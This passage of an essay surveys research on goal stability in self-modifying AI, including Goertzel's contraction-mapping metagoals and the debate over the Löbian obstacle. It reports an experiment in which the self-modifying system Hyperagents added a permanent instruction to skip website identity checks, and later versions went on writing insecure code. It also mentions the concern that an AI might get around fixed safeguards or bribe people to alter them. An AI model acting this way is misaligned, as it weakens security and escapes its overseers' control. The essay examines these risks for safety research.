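Ben Goertzel proposed a fixed Goal Evaluator in 2010. Goertzel (2024) returned to the problem with different mathematics in *Metagoals Endowing Self-Modifying AGI Systems with Goal Stability or Moderated Goal Evolution*. He no longer trusted fixed parts, because he expected an advanced AI to work around them, or to persuade or bribe somebody to change them. He wanted the AI to have a *metagoal*, a goal about how its other goals may change.

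One version relies on the contraction mapping theorem. Let F be the rule that turns each state x of a system into the next, and let d measure the distance between states. F is a contraction if there is a number c below 1 such that, for all x and y,

d(F(x), F(y)) ≤ c × d(x, y).

By the theorem, applying F repeatedly then leads to a single state that F leaves unchanged, wherever the system starts. Goertzel applied this to probability distributions over everything the AI might be doing, but one number is enough to show the idea. Suppose an AI's concern for human welfare starts at 100, and each rewrite halves its distance from 60. It goes to 80, 70, 65 and so on, and settles at 60.

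If it worked, this method would answer the argument from accumulating error without a proof for every rewrite. Suppose each rewrite introduces an error of up to 1 point. Later rewrites shrink the earlier errors, so in the long run the AI stays within 2 points of 60. But that is still far from the 100 the designers wanted. A contraction makes the final goal stable, but that goal is the original one only if F leaves the original unchanged.

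Goertzel also considered letting goals evolve at a limited pace, which he thought might suit an open-ended mind better. But limiting the pace doesn't limit how far goals can eventually move. A thousand changes of 0.1 points can take a goal from 100 to 0, much as the one-percent pills turn Gandhi into a murderer. Goertzel only sketched his proofs and didn't expect a complete solution that was both general and realistic. Someone would still have to show that a real AI's rewrites behave like a contraction.

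### What research in 2026 takes from the programme

Later research draws most clearly on the programme's work on programs that read each other's code. Duclaux and colleagues used the mathematics from that work in their 2026 proofs, in a field that economists and computer scientists also study.

Research on self-improving language models draws on the older ideas more often for problems and vocabulary than for working tools. *Self-Reference in Large Language Models*, which designs around the Löbian obstacle, is an exception. In *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models*, Zhang, Yuan and Zhang (2026) credit Yudkowsky with defining recursive self-improvement as an increase in a system's ability to improve itself. Their proofs use Kleene's recursion theorem, a 1930s result implying that a program can obtain and use its own code. They show that a self-improving program built this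 way is equivalent, in a certain sense, to Schmidhuber's Gödel machine.

In their October survey, *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models*, Pu, Gao and colleagues (2026) ask how an AI's constraints can survive changes to the system and to the procedure that improves it. Their question is much the same as the one Yudkowsky had asked about goals. But they start their definition of self-improvement from a textbook definition of machine learning, and they look for evidence in tests of successive versions, audits and the ability to undo changes.

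Roesner and Kohno gave the self-modifying system Hyperagents some programming tasks that involved websites whose identities weren't properly certified. The part of the system that makes improvements added a permanent instruction to skip the identity check. Later versions inherited the instruction and wrote insecure code for ordinary tasks, even after further rounds of improvement on tasks without such websites.

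### Clearer problems or the wrong model

The programme's defenders can cite that experiment as an example of the problem they described. A self-modifying system accepted a change that looked useful, and its successors kept the damage. The experiment supports the claim that any self-improving AI needs a way to preserve important properties. It gives less support to the theorems, because Roesner and Kohno found the fault by testing, and an ordinary software engineer might have worried about it without knowing Löb's theorem.

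In his reply to the reviewers, Soares defended the use of logic, though he didn't expect practical AI to be based on it. He used it because it was the best tool available for describing claims such as "this program outputs 7". He thought real systems would rely on rules of thumb, but that these probably wouldn't work well if they approximated a method that fails even in theory. Yudkowsky, in comments that Soares attached, expected most of the benefit to come from stating problems clearly enough for others to see that they were unsolved. He thought the eventual solutions would be simple, and that complicated proofs were a sign that people were still struggling with a confusing subject.

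The critics' evidence is the AI that companies built. One adviser in 2016 expected AI systems to be "heuristic reasoners" that would use logic when it helped but would not fundamentally think by proving theorems. This describes the language models of 2026 well, including those that write formal proofs. Another adviser suspected that the Löbian obstacle would not be a problem for a system that judged its own reliability from experience, as people do. Soares agreed with most of this but disagreed mainly about how dangerous it would be to build such systems without understanding how they reason. He was also more hopeful that basic research could change which kind of AI came first.

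The critics were right on that last point, since the research did not change the kind of AI that companies built. The disagreement about danger is still open. The programme identified problems that later researchers recognise, including the Löbian obstacle. Its defenders have less evidence for their hope that studying ideal reasoners would help people build safer real ones. Demski has started a second, more speculative line of work, trying to guess what practical advice the theory will eventually give so that machine learning researchers can try it now. In MATS's account, he still makes only a conditional claim for the main research, that it "would produce relevant advice for AI engineering" if it goes well.
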